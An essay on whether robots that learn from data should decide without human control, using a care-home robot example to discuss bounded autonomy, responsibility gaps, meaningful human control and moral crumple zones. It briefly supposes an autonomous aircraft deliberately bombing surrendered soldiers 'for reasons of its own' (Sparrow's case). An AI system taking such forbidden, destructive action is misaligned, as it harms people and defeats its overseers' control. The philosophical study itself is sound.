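# Should Robots Decide from Accumulated Data without Human Control? The Ethical Case for and against Bounded Autonomy

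## What it means for a robot to decide from data, and to have its autonomy bounded

Robot autonomy is a robot's capacity to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. For most of their history, industrial robots hardly needed it. An arm on a production line repeated its motion in surroundings that engineers had arranged to prevent surprises, and a supervisor stepped in when something unexpected happened. Delivery robots, self-driving cars and legged machines work in places that nobody has arranged for them. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, that designers cannot list in advance everything such machines will meet, and that the machines cannot count on a person to handle each surprise.

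Designers increasingly train a robot on accumulated data instead of listing what it should do. The data consist of recordings of people doing the task, logs of the robot's own attempts, and the corrections people made along the way. The robot then acts on what it learned from these records, often among people who never chose to work with a robot. This raises the question of how much it should decide without anyone's approval.

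A hypothetical care home robot with wheels and two arms carries meals to residents' rooms, brings water when their pills are due, and runs baths. These chores are ordinary, but their risks differ a good deal. Saying that the robot "decides" means only that it selects one action when it could have taken another, and doesn't imply that it has a mind.

### One decision, from sensing to acting

The robot enters a room with a glass of water. The resident is propped up in bed and seems to be dozing. Alaieri and Vellino's *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* divides what the robot does next into five stages. First, it obtains information: camera images, distances, the force on its gripper and the entry in the medication round. Second, it analyses that information, sorting the pixels into a bed, a person with closed eyes and a table with a newspaper on it. Third, it generates options, such as setting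 the glass on the table, speaking to the resident, waiting or calling a carer. Fourth, it selects one, for example setting the glass on the table. Fifth, it acts by turning that choice into motor commands for its arm.

Alaieri and Vellino consider generating options and selecting among them to be the ethically important parts of a robot's decision. Generation is easy to underrate, but a robot cannot choose to call a carer if it never generates that option, however well it ranks the others.

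Gammelli and colleagues describe a similar process in three steps, seeing, thinking and acting, and stress that these form a cycle. When the glass touches the newspaper and slides, the next camera frame shows it sliding, and the robot begins a new decision. In practice the parts run side by side at different speeds. On a drone, object detection may run about 30 times a second while the flight controller runs 200 times a second.

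Older designs use separate software for each stage. Many newer robots run on a single vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Gammelli and colleagues note that the stages blur in such a model, although the robot still has to perform each of them. This can make a decision harder to check. When the stages are separate, an engineer can inspect the list of options and see that "call a carer" came second, but a model that goes straight from image to movement may not contain such a list.

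### How a policy comes out of data

Engineers call the learned rule a policy and write it π(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given an observation o and an instruction l. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) explains that a generative policy covers many acceptable ways of doing a task, and that the robot draws a short sequence of movements from the policy's distribution each time. It may grip the glass from the left on Monday and from above on Tuesday. Both grips may be fine, but a successful trial shows the care home only that the sequence drawn that time worked.

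Training usually starts with people steering the robot through the task. The training procedure then adjusts the policy until the robot's movements resemble these demonstrations. However, small errors compound, and a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrators. To address these known weaknesses, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence added the robot's own attempts and human takeovers to the data in *π∗0.6*.

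The method runs in a loop. The robot tries the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure, sometimes seizing the controls midway to show how to recover. A second model then learns to estimate, from any camera view, how far the robot is from finishing. That estimate, V, yields a score for each action, which reinforcement-learning researchers call its advantage:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

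Here r is the reward at each step and N is the number of steps the method looks ahead. Suppose the robot loses one point per step and seems to be 100 steps from delivering the glass. Ten steps later, it seems to be 80 steps away. The score is −10 − 80 + 100, or +10, so the movement did better than expected. If the robot had knocked the glass and ended up 150 steps away, the score would have been −60. Training keeps both good and bad movements but tags each one, and in use the robot runs with the tag set to "good". One robot trained this way made espresso for 13 hours straight. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures.

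*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes robots that pool their attempts and share one policy, with up to 96 of them training on a single task. When an attempt fails, the system takes roughly the last three seconds before the failure, searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar stretches, and trains more heavily on those. The researchers tested each policy over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no data. Across five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box, the mean success rate was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections, and 97.3% after the fleet had learned from its own logs.

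In the last phase, people gave no demonstrations or corrections, but they still marked every attempt as a success or a failure, watched over safety and reset the scene. More data did not always help. Training with eight robots made the policy worse on two of the tasks, possibly because so few robots had not collected enough successes to match their failures. Choosing what counts as a success is also an ethical decision. If staff in the care home mark "glass delivered" as a success, the policy gets better at delivering glasses, even if the resident wanted to sleep.

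So data gathered in use changes later behaviour, sometimes in robots that did not gather it. A spill in one room may alter how every robot in the home carries water the following week, without anyone editing the code. Retraining is not necessary either. The system in *Dejavu* (2025) leaves its main model frozen and keeps a growing bank of past experience. It looks up a similar moment and adds a small correction to the movement the frozen model proposes. A manager who hears that "the model has not changed" since the safety check therefore cannot conclude that the robot will behave as it did then.

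Programmed automation also copes with variation, as Gammelli and colleagues note, but its designers have anticipated the variations and built in the responses. A factory welding robot constantly adjusts its motors in a workspace engineers designed along with it. Its behaviour changes when somebody changes the program. Alaieri and Vellino, writing just after the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol, argued that this difference matters for trust, because installed rules give predictable outcomes, whereas a robot that revises its choices from experience may be neither fully predictable beforehand nor explainable afterwards.

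That contrast applies well to the large vision-language-action models but less well to learning in general. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a supervisor corrects the robot in plain language, and a code-writing language model turns the correction into a reusable program in a lasting library of skills. "Don't put the glass on the newspaper" would then be stored in a file that a person can open. A real care-home robot would probably combine a learned policy for handling objects with a speed limit that a programmer wrote. Whether such limits hold while the learned policy keeps changing is a separate problem.

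### In, on and out of the loop

It is still unclear how much control the carer has. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) defines the three usual terms for a person's role. The article concerns software security, but the definitions also apply here. A person is in the loop when the machine prepares an action but carries it out only after that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the machine acts while that person watches and can veto or halt it. People are out of the loop when the machine acts and they hear about it afterwards or never.

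A robot is semi-autonomous when it does part of a task, or proposes an action, while a person does or approves the rest. The term covers different degrees of human control. On a ten-point scale used in *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a robot at level 4 proposes an action and the person remains free to choose another. At level 6, the robot announces its decision, gives the person a limited time to veto it, and then goes ahead. A carer who is supporting another resident with both hands will miss the chance to veto, and the robot will act without the carer's approval.

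The scale comes from an influential framework, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The framework also divides automation into stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), and this division is more useful here than the scale. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a robot can be autonomous in one stage and not in another. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* gives the example of an assistive robot that the user controls with eye movements and brain signals. At the lowest setting, the user directs the driving, picks the object and commands each action. At the middle setting, the user only looks at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself, but the user still picks the object and issues the commands. At the highest setting, the user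 chooses a food or a drink and the robot does everything else.

The care home might divide its three chores along similar lines.

| Chore | The robot settles | A carer settles | Where the carer stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying meals | Route, speed, when to give way in the corridor | Who gets which meal | Out of the loop until the log arrives after lunch |
| Water for pills | How to grip the glass and where to set it down | Whether to wake somebody, and the pills themselves | On the loop, with a stop button |
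| Running a bath | Filling the tub and measuring the water | The temperature, and each start | In the loop |

Skill and autonomy are separate. The robot may be excellent at filling baths and still have to ask every time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the same point about software: a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, so designers choose how much autonomy it has.

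*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 of them used "autonomous" purely as a label, with no definition stated or implied. This vagueness can make findings appear to conflict. One study in the review reports that more autonomy raises people's trust in a robot, and another reports that it lowers trust. They may both be right, since the first seems to have measured autonomy by how little people intervened and the other by how clever the robot was. Kim and colleagues also reject the assumption that human and robot involvement must add up to a fixed total, since a drone swarm can pursue goals very actively while its operator is just as busy. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends replacing the single label with four separate descriptions: what the robot can sense, plan and do; what the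 AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and answers for the result.

### Kaber's objection to "semi-autonomous"

Some researchers define autonomy more strictly and would reject most of this vocabulary. *David Kaber Abstracts* (Kaber, 2026), a page of talk summaries, lists the requirements for autonomy as viability in context, self-governance in forming goals, and independence in performing a defined task. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024), a chapter on military systems whose concepts do not depend on that setting, describes the fuller framework that Kaber published in 2018. In that framework, an agent is viable if it can maintain its basic functions where it is, independent if it performs without help from other agents, and self-governing if it is free to define its goals and work out a strategy for reaching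 them.

The care-home robot can meet two of Kaber's three conditions for autonomy. It is viable on the ward if it can cope with carpets, wet bathroom floors and its own battery, and it is independent if it finishes the lunch round without help. It falls short on self-governance, because people gave it its goals, such as getting residents to drink more water and delivering pills at two. At most it sets itself subgoals, such as clearing the newspaper off the table. On Kaber's account, an agent must score high on all three facets in a given context, and one without self-governance is automated, however sophisticated it is. Autonomy in this sense has no degrees, so "semi-autonomous" is a misnomer. *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (Scali and Macredie, 2019) adopts much the same conditions and adds that once people vet an agent's decisions before it acts, the agent has lost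 its autonomy in decision-making and works as an adviser.

The objection is partly right, because the phrase "semi-autonomous robot" leaves unclear which part of autonomy is missing, and a buyer should ask. But the strict definition covers very few machines. Schraagen makes this complaint about demanding definitions in general: they exclude nearly every machine in service, yet the excluded machines have the same effects under another name. A bath run by a robot can scald someone whether or not the robot chose its own purpose. "Semi-autonomous" is still a useful term for a division of labour, as long as someone specifies which stages the robot handles.

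### Two senses of bounded autonomy

Schraagen treats full autonomy as an ideal that no machine reaches, much as the economist Herbert Simon treated full rationality. Simon observed that the problems people face far exceed their capacity to solve them, so people build a simplified model of the situation, behave reasonably with respect to that model, and settle for an option that is good enough. Schraagen applies this idea to machines by relaxing each of Kaber's facets. Instead of being viable anywhere, a machine has a limited set of functions that hold up for a limited time. It is independent only within parameters that people fixed beforehand. It governs itself only in the sense that it performs in line with goals people desire, using what it acquired in controlled training and a model of its surroundings that it keeps updating. On this definition, a system's capacity for autonomy is "very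 limited compared with the variety of the environments" it would have to adapt to.

Every robot's autonomy is bounded in this sense, whatever its owners decide. The care-home robot acts on a model of beds, tables, glasses and people, and its actions may be quite sensible given that model. But if its training data included no oxygen tubes, it may mistake a tube across the floor for a cable or not detect it at all.

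Engineers also use "bounded autonomy" for limits that people set deliberately. In Ghanem's framework, it means that a machine acts alone within a range of actions that an accountable person has authorised in advance. Those actions have limited consequences, and the organisation can undo them within an acceptable time. A supervisor can halt the machine while it works and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. Any action outside the range must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it. Under this rule, a robot might set down a glass, since anyone can pick it up again, but if a resident were sliding out of a chair, it could only raise the alarm unless someone had already authorised it to lift them.

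Schraagen also comes close to this meaning when he separates mission autonomy from platform autonomy. Mission autonomy covers what the machine should do and within which constraints, and he assigns it to people, both the commander and the many others who design, test and evaluate the system. Platform autonomy is what the machine does by itself. In the care home, the manager, the nurses and the manufacturer would set the mission together, and the robot would choose where to put the glass.

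Still, the two meanings can differ, and problems arise when they do. A home might authorise the robot to enter every bedroom, including those with equipment that was absent from its training data. The robot would then be inside the limits people set but outside the range of situations its model can handle. A home might also confine a very capable robot to the corridor. A sensible boundary lies well within the range where the model works, but no one can determine that range by inspecting the robot, and it changes as the robot learns. From here on, "bounded autonomy" has the engineering meaning that a robot decides alone inside limits set by people and must stop or ask outside them. The boundary is this set of limits, which may concern tasks, places, speeds, forces, levels of uncertainty or kinds of consequence.

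People disagree about how much a robot should decide on its own. Some think people should keep control, so that a robot may propose and assist but a person approves what it does. Others think a robot should decide wherever it does so better than the people who would otherwise decide. Defenders of bounded autonomy would let a robot decide freely within limits that people have set.

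## The case for keeping people in control of robots' decisions

People who want humans to keep control often start from what happens after an accident. Suppose a stroke has left a resident of the care home unable to swallow safely. Water could get into her lungs and cause pneumonia, so a nurse orders that she have nothing by mouth. The order goes into the nursing notes, but the robot follows the medication schedule, which still lists pills with water at two o'clock. The robot brings her a glass of water, she drinks it, and she falls seriously ill.

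Advocates of human control argue that somebody should answer for a harm like this. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and control, and nobody can foresee or control what a robot that learns from data will do by itself. They conclude that the home should either keep a person in charge of the decision or do without the robot. Some philosophers add that even a robot that never made mistakes should leave certain decisions to people, because the resident has a claim to human judgement.

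### Whether anyone is to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the claim about foresight and control that most later authors discuss. Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and anyone who runs it according to the manual takes over responsibility for the results. For example, the person who lit a candle is to blame if it burns the house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

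This arrangement gradually breaks down with learning machines. Engineers can no longer read through the machine's rules and correct them, and a machine that keeps learning in use has to make errors to improve. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect it. If it would be unjust to blame either of them, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm the machine caused.

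Matthias thought society could no longer do without such machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws rather than keep people in control. He also doubted that supervision would help much, since some machines have better information than their supervisors and others act too fast. He remarked that nobody would need the machines if a human expert could check each one. Defenders of human control accept his account of the problem but reject his conclusion, because people can still check some actions in time, as when a nurse checks a glass of water before anyone drinks it.

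But Matthias's premise about foresight is too strong. He sets aside statistical knowledge of a machine's errors because it cannot rule out any particular error, yet people are regularly held responsible for risks they knew about. The robots that learned from their fleet's logs still failed at folding T-shirts and similar tasks about once in 37 attempts. If a water-carrying robot failed that often, a manager who sent it to 37 residents should expect about one failure and could hardly call it unforeseeable.

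Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers who could be blamed if an autonomous aircraft, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted that risk. A machine that learns may also choose in ways its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commanding officer becomes less fair the more the aircraft chooses for itself. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell doesn't pick its target. The machine itself could be held responsible only if it could be punished, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer that could move people to sympathy or remorse.

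He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to answer for what they do. He believes a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons. He grants that requiring a person to approve each lethal act would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets too fast for people and enemies attack the communication links. A care home faces neither pressure, but a shortage of staff could similarly lead it to stop requiring human approval.

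Sparrow's argument depends on how independent the machine is. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray, for which the officer who orders their use remains responsible. The care-home robot is similar to those weapons. It takes its goals from people, and it brought the glass because the medication round listed one. By his reasoning, responsibility therefore falls on whoever put the robot into service without making sure it could read the nurse's order.

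Königs (2022) develops this kind of reply in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He describes an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to find out what could go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not control the vehicle or predict precisely what it would do, but she is plainly to blame because she failed to take reasonable care. The same is true of anyone who is reckless or malicious. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where everyone took due care, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is innocent with an autonomous one. He adds that such narrow gaps wouldn't encourage carelessness, since careless people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment.

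This answers the fear that nobody will ever be to blame, but it depends heavily on what "due care" means. With the water, due care would certainly have included connecting the robot to the nursing notes, and perhaps checking after each retraining that it still stops when it finds an order against drinking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, raise this difficulty against Simpson and Müller, two philosophers who compare robots to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault. Engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set a comparable standard for a learning system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against leaving the standard to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect when a well-informed outsider would disagree.

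Other authors deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists who would halt the technology and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the harms are either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think what matters is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Königs thinks that any gaps that do exist are not much of a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Their dispute is largely about a word, since Königs had already said that if the definition of a gap includes its being a problem, he would simply deny that gaps exist.

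Santoni de Sio and Mecacci more usefully distinguish four responsibility gaps, each a different sense in which "nobody is responsible." The glass of water could create any of these gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The nurse, the manager and the manufacturer each have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affects | The nurse cannot tell the resident's daughter why the robot went ahead |
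| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | The council that runs the home relies on a contractor that will not disclose how its software works |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Nobody thought it was their task to find out which records the robot reads |

Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap, the only kind of responsibility gap that concerns blame, but still finds gaps in accountability and active responsibility. A care home could therefore meet Königs's challenge and identify a negligent manager, yet still be unable to tell the family what happened. Robots' learning is also not the only cause of responsibility gaps. Large organisations caused harms that were no particular person's fault long before they had robots.

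In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check": a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. The care-home manager might sign one when the robot arrives. But her signature would not affect whether she is to blame for what the robot does, because blame depends on whether she did something wrong. It could commit her to explaining what happened or to paying compensation, which is a matter for the law.

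The family may most want an explanation. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but he cannot dismiss the death either. The parents may demand that he acknowledge his part in it, describe the precautions he took, and assure them that he meant no harm. With a self-driving vehicle, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users all play a part, so Kiener sees many people responsible, rather than the gap in responsibility that others see. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise looks for responsibility along the whole military chain of command.

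Kiener's account makes it easier to find someone who must answer, but it weakens the case for having a person approve each action. The people who built and ran the vehicle can be answerable for the manoeuvre that killed someone without having approved it. The care-home manager could answer to the resident's daughter because she chose the robot and gave it its tasks, even if nobody was watching it that afternoon. Kiener acknowledges that an abundance of responsibility is difficult to deal with in practice. A daughter who goes from the nurse to the manager to the manufacturer may get three partial answers. The argument from responsibility is a good reason to name someone in advance who understands the robot and has a duty to explain what it does, but it doesn't show that this person must approve the robot's actions.

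### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks, though people still disagree about what it means. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a precise account of it in 2018, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

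Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions, which apply to the machine together with the people and procedures around it. The tracking condition requires this whole system to respond demonstrably to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use knows enough about what the system can and cannot do, understands that others may legitimately call on them to answer for what it does, and is capable of answering.

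In the case of the glass of water, the relevant reason is that this resident cannot swallow. One way to test for tracking is to change the reason and see whether the action changes with it. The robot should leave the glass on the trolley while the order is in force, and bring it if a therapist finds that the resident can swallow again. Instead, it would bring the water either way, because the order is in a file it never reads. The system fails to track the reason, and it would still fail if a carer who had not seen the order stood beside the robot with a stop button. The robot itself doesn't need to understand strokes, however. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the people in the system can respond to the reasons, so the home could have a nurse fill glasses only for residents who may drink.

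The case is harder if the resident asks for water herself. She is thirsty, she may fully understand the risk, and her reasons surely count. The robot cannot follow both her reasons and the nurse's, and the tracking condition does not rank them. Somebody has to decide beforehand whose reasons prevail, or the robot has to fetch a person.

Tracing fails for a different reason. No one person knows enough to see the danger, although three people together do. The nurse knows about the order but believes that the robot reads her notes. An engineer at the manufacturer knows that the robot reads only the medication round but has never heard of this resident. The manager knows neither fact. The remedy is for the home to teach the nurse in charge where the robot gets its instructions and what it tends to get wrong, and to let her hold back the water round until she is satisfied. She would need another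 lesson whenever retraining changed the robot's behaviour.

A system can meet both conditions without a person in the loop. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that an unsupervised machine may remain under meaningful human control if its surroundings are easy enough for it to interpret, as with a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with clear signs. A robot carrying meals along the care home's corridor might qualify. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are much more doubtful about machines that reprogram themselves in ways nobody can show to follow human reasons.

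Putting a person in the loop also does not guarantee control. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, observe that the person may lack the information to intervene sensibly, or may control one part of the system but have no influence over another equally important part. They recommend variable autonomy, which lets a user take over some or all of a robot's functions and hand them back as circumstances change. The nurse might let the robot drive itself to the room but hand over the glass herself.

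### Decisions that call for a human being

The arguments so far concern mistakes and who answers for them. Some people think that leaving certain decisions about a person to a machine wrongs her, even if the machine decides well and a manager is ready to answer for every decision.

Sparrow comes close to this position when he argues that respect for enemies in war requires, at a minimum, that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He makes a similar point about anti-personnel mines. Although someone decides to lay the mine, nobody decides that the particular passer-by it kills should die. The same problem applies to the common reply that people have already made the decision by writing the robot's rules, because a rule about residents in general is not a judgement about any particular resident.

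Suppose the woman who had the stroke is now dying and begs for a sip of water. The water may shorten her life, but it may also be one of the few pleasures she has left. A robot might make the same decision as a good nurse, but a nurse can be moved by the woman's pleas, give their own reasons for the decision, and live with it afterwards.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument about weapons, which *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises and rejects. They hold that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code, and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. Learning from data may weaken the point about codes, since nobody writes out a learned policy as a set of rules, but it does little to weaken the point about reasons. A policy trained on nurses' choices might copy them very accurately without any concern for the resident.

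Königs thinks that respect carries little weight here. He says that saving a single life should obviously come before sending a message of respect, and that respect can be shown in other ways, such as putting up monuments to the dead. By the same reasoning, care home residents might sensibly prefer a robot that prevented more choking than the nurses did. But monuments honour people who can no longer object, so they are a poor substitute in a care home, where the resident is alive and wants somebody to reconsider.

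A resident's claim to have a human decide is most convincing when her wishes and interests conflict, as in decisions about whether to override a refusal, bathe her despite her protests, or deny her a drink. It doesn't extend to choices like which way the robot goes round a laundry basket. Residents can presumably waive the claim, and some might prefer that a robot, rather than a stranger, run the bath.

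### From software agents to robots

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against full autonomy because of its risks. They rank software agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out tasks, by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code on its own. They then consider how each level affects values such as privacy, security, truthfulness and safety. They find benefits as well as risks, but conclude that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that the risks to safety are the most worrying. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than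 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

The claim in their title does not apply to the care-home robot. It runs a learned policy and does not write its own code, so it falls below the level of autonomy they want developers to avoid, although a robot that turns spoken corrections into new programs comes closer to it. Their broader finding about risk is more relevant, and in some respects it applies more strongly to robots, because a robot can directly cause injuries that cannot be undone, such as scalds. The residents also did not hand over control themselves, since the home did it for them.

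Other differences make the robot easier to control. It can be in only one room at a time, people nearby can see what it is doing, and it often has a safe state, such as standing still, in which it harms nobody. Stopping is not always safe, though, because a bath keeps filling if the robot stops while the hot tap is running. And even if a more autonomous robot is riskier than a less autonomous version of the same machine, a care home has to compare the robot with the carers it has, and with residents going thirsty when none of them is free.

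### The moral crumple zone

Human control can also harm the person who is supposed to have it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system may be blamed for events they had little control over. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

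Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who cite Elish on scapegoating, examine a crash that shows how it can happen. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who was in a position to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find it too simple to treat her as the only person in control. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests in the hope of attracting technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities both deserve some of the moral blame, at least at first sight.

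Now suppose the care home adds an approval screen. At two o'clock, a carer with twelve residents to look after gets a request to approve the robot taking water to room 9. She has not seen the nurse's order, which the request doesn't mention, and she has already answered thirty requests like it. She taps "yes", and the log records her name and the time. The family, who would otherwise have asked the manager and the manufacturer what went wrong, can now blame the carer for approving the glass of water. The screen was meant to close the responsibility gap, but it has led to the injustice Matthias wanted to prevent, in which people are blamed for machines they could not sufficiently control.

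Defenders of human control can reply that this is an argument only against sham control. The carer had no means of judging the request, so she never controlled the action, and anyone who had applied the tracing condition would have found the flaw before the robot went into service. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that one aim of the condition is to prevent scapegoating. A carer with real control would have the order against drinking shown to her on the screen, have time to read it, and be free to refuse the request without falling behind on her round. If the home denied her any of these, whoever organised the round would be to blame.

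This reply is sound, but real control takes time. If a proper check takes one minute and the robot makes sixty requests in a shift, the carer spends an hour on approvals, and she might have done better to do the work herself. If the home allows her five seconds for each, she is back in the crumple zone, blamed for errors she had no time to catch. She also depends on what the screen shows her. Sparrow points out that a fighter pilot may have the last word on whether to fire and still depend on a computer to identify which aircraft are hostile. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The evidence may also show that people regularly miss a robot's errors even with good information and enough time. In that case, most human control will turn out to be sham, and the distinction between real and sham control will protect very few carers.

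The most practical solution is to ask carers for far fewer approvals. The home could let the robot carry meals along the corridor without asking anyone, but have the nurse in charge check the notes and decide who may drink.

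## The case for letting robots decide where they decide better

A care home that stops asking carers to approve a robot's decisions only because they are busy would presumably bring approvals back if it could hire more staff. Other people think the home should be glad to drop approvals wherever the robot decides better than the carers.

Suppose the home finds that residents suffered fewer scalds over a year when the robot chose the bath temperature than when carers did. Supporters of robot decisions would argue that a bath should be judged mainly by what happens to the resident, and that the robot does her less harm than a carer would. If a carer had to approve the temperature, some of the carer's mistakes would return and the resident would lose the benefit. Supporters would therefore conclude that requiring approval is wrong.

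The best-known version of this argument concerns cars. In an interview on New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin put American road deaths at more than 100 a day and said the country would have declared war on a disease that killed so many. He has also compared driverless cars to a drug that does so well in a trial that doctors end it early because continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites both this comparison and the opposite one, from a writer who thinks regulators would have halted any drug trial with as many deaths as the road tests of driverless cars. But deaths in a trial count against a drug only if they outnumber those in the comparison group. Consent would be a stronger objection, since pedestrians, unlike trial patients, haven't agreed to take part.

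### Drunk drivers and drunk robots

Robert Sparrow opposes the military use of autonomous weapons, but he supports driverless cars if they are safe enough. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, they argue, driving should be illegal because anyone who takes the wheel adds an unnecessary risk, as a drunk driver does now.

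They base this on the risk to third parties, because people arguably have a right to risk their own lives. They expect pressure to come first from the courts, for example when an injured pedestrian sues a driver who switched off a safer system. They don't expect an immediate ban, since people keep their cars for about ten years.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey remark that Sparrow and Howard offer little argument for the comparison, and supply one themselves. Suppose two ways of reaching the same end are equally available and about equally effective and burdensome, but one puts other people at a significantly higher risk of death or injury. Bhargava and Berkey hold that nobody may then use the riskier way. They would count even 5 or 10% more risk as significant when it falls on a large population. They also think a slightly stronger principle best explains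 why drunk driving is wrong: people must choose the safer way even if it brings a modest extra burden, such as waiting to sober up. Losing the pleasure of driving is another modest burden, and people who enjoy it can still drive on a racetrack.

Their argument can extend to any task that meets the same conditions. For the bath, the robot would have to be available, cost about as much as a carer, serve the purposes of a bath as well as a carer does, and put the resident at less risk. If a robot met all these conditions and a home still had its carers set the temperature, the home would be exposing residents to a needless risk of scalds.

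However, a resident differs from a pedestrian. Both are at risk, but the bath is the resident's own, and she might accept a slightly higher chance of a scald to have a carer she likes run it. The home can ask her which she prefers, whereas nobody can ask every pedestrian which driver they prefer. The comparison with drunk driving therefore shows that the home shouldn't impose human control on a resident who wants the safer robot, but not that it may impose the robot on her. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, drew a similar line for cars. It thought that society might have a duty to introduce automated driving if it reduced harm, but found it ethically questionable to force people by law to use fully automated transport if this meant submitting to the demands of the technology.

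### Whether approval removes the gain

Even if the robot chooses temperatures better than carers do, a carer's approval might still make the baths safer. Sparrow and Howard doubt that human supervision works this way for cars. They expect an ordinary person supervising a car that is 99.9% reliable to stop paying attention quickly. That person then needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to work out what is happening on the road, which is too long if a child runs out from behind a parked car. People who seldom drive will also lose the skill they need in an emergency. And a car that needs a supervisor is useless to anyone who cannot drive.

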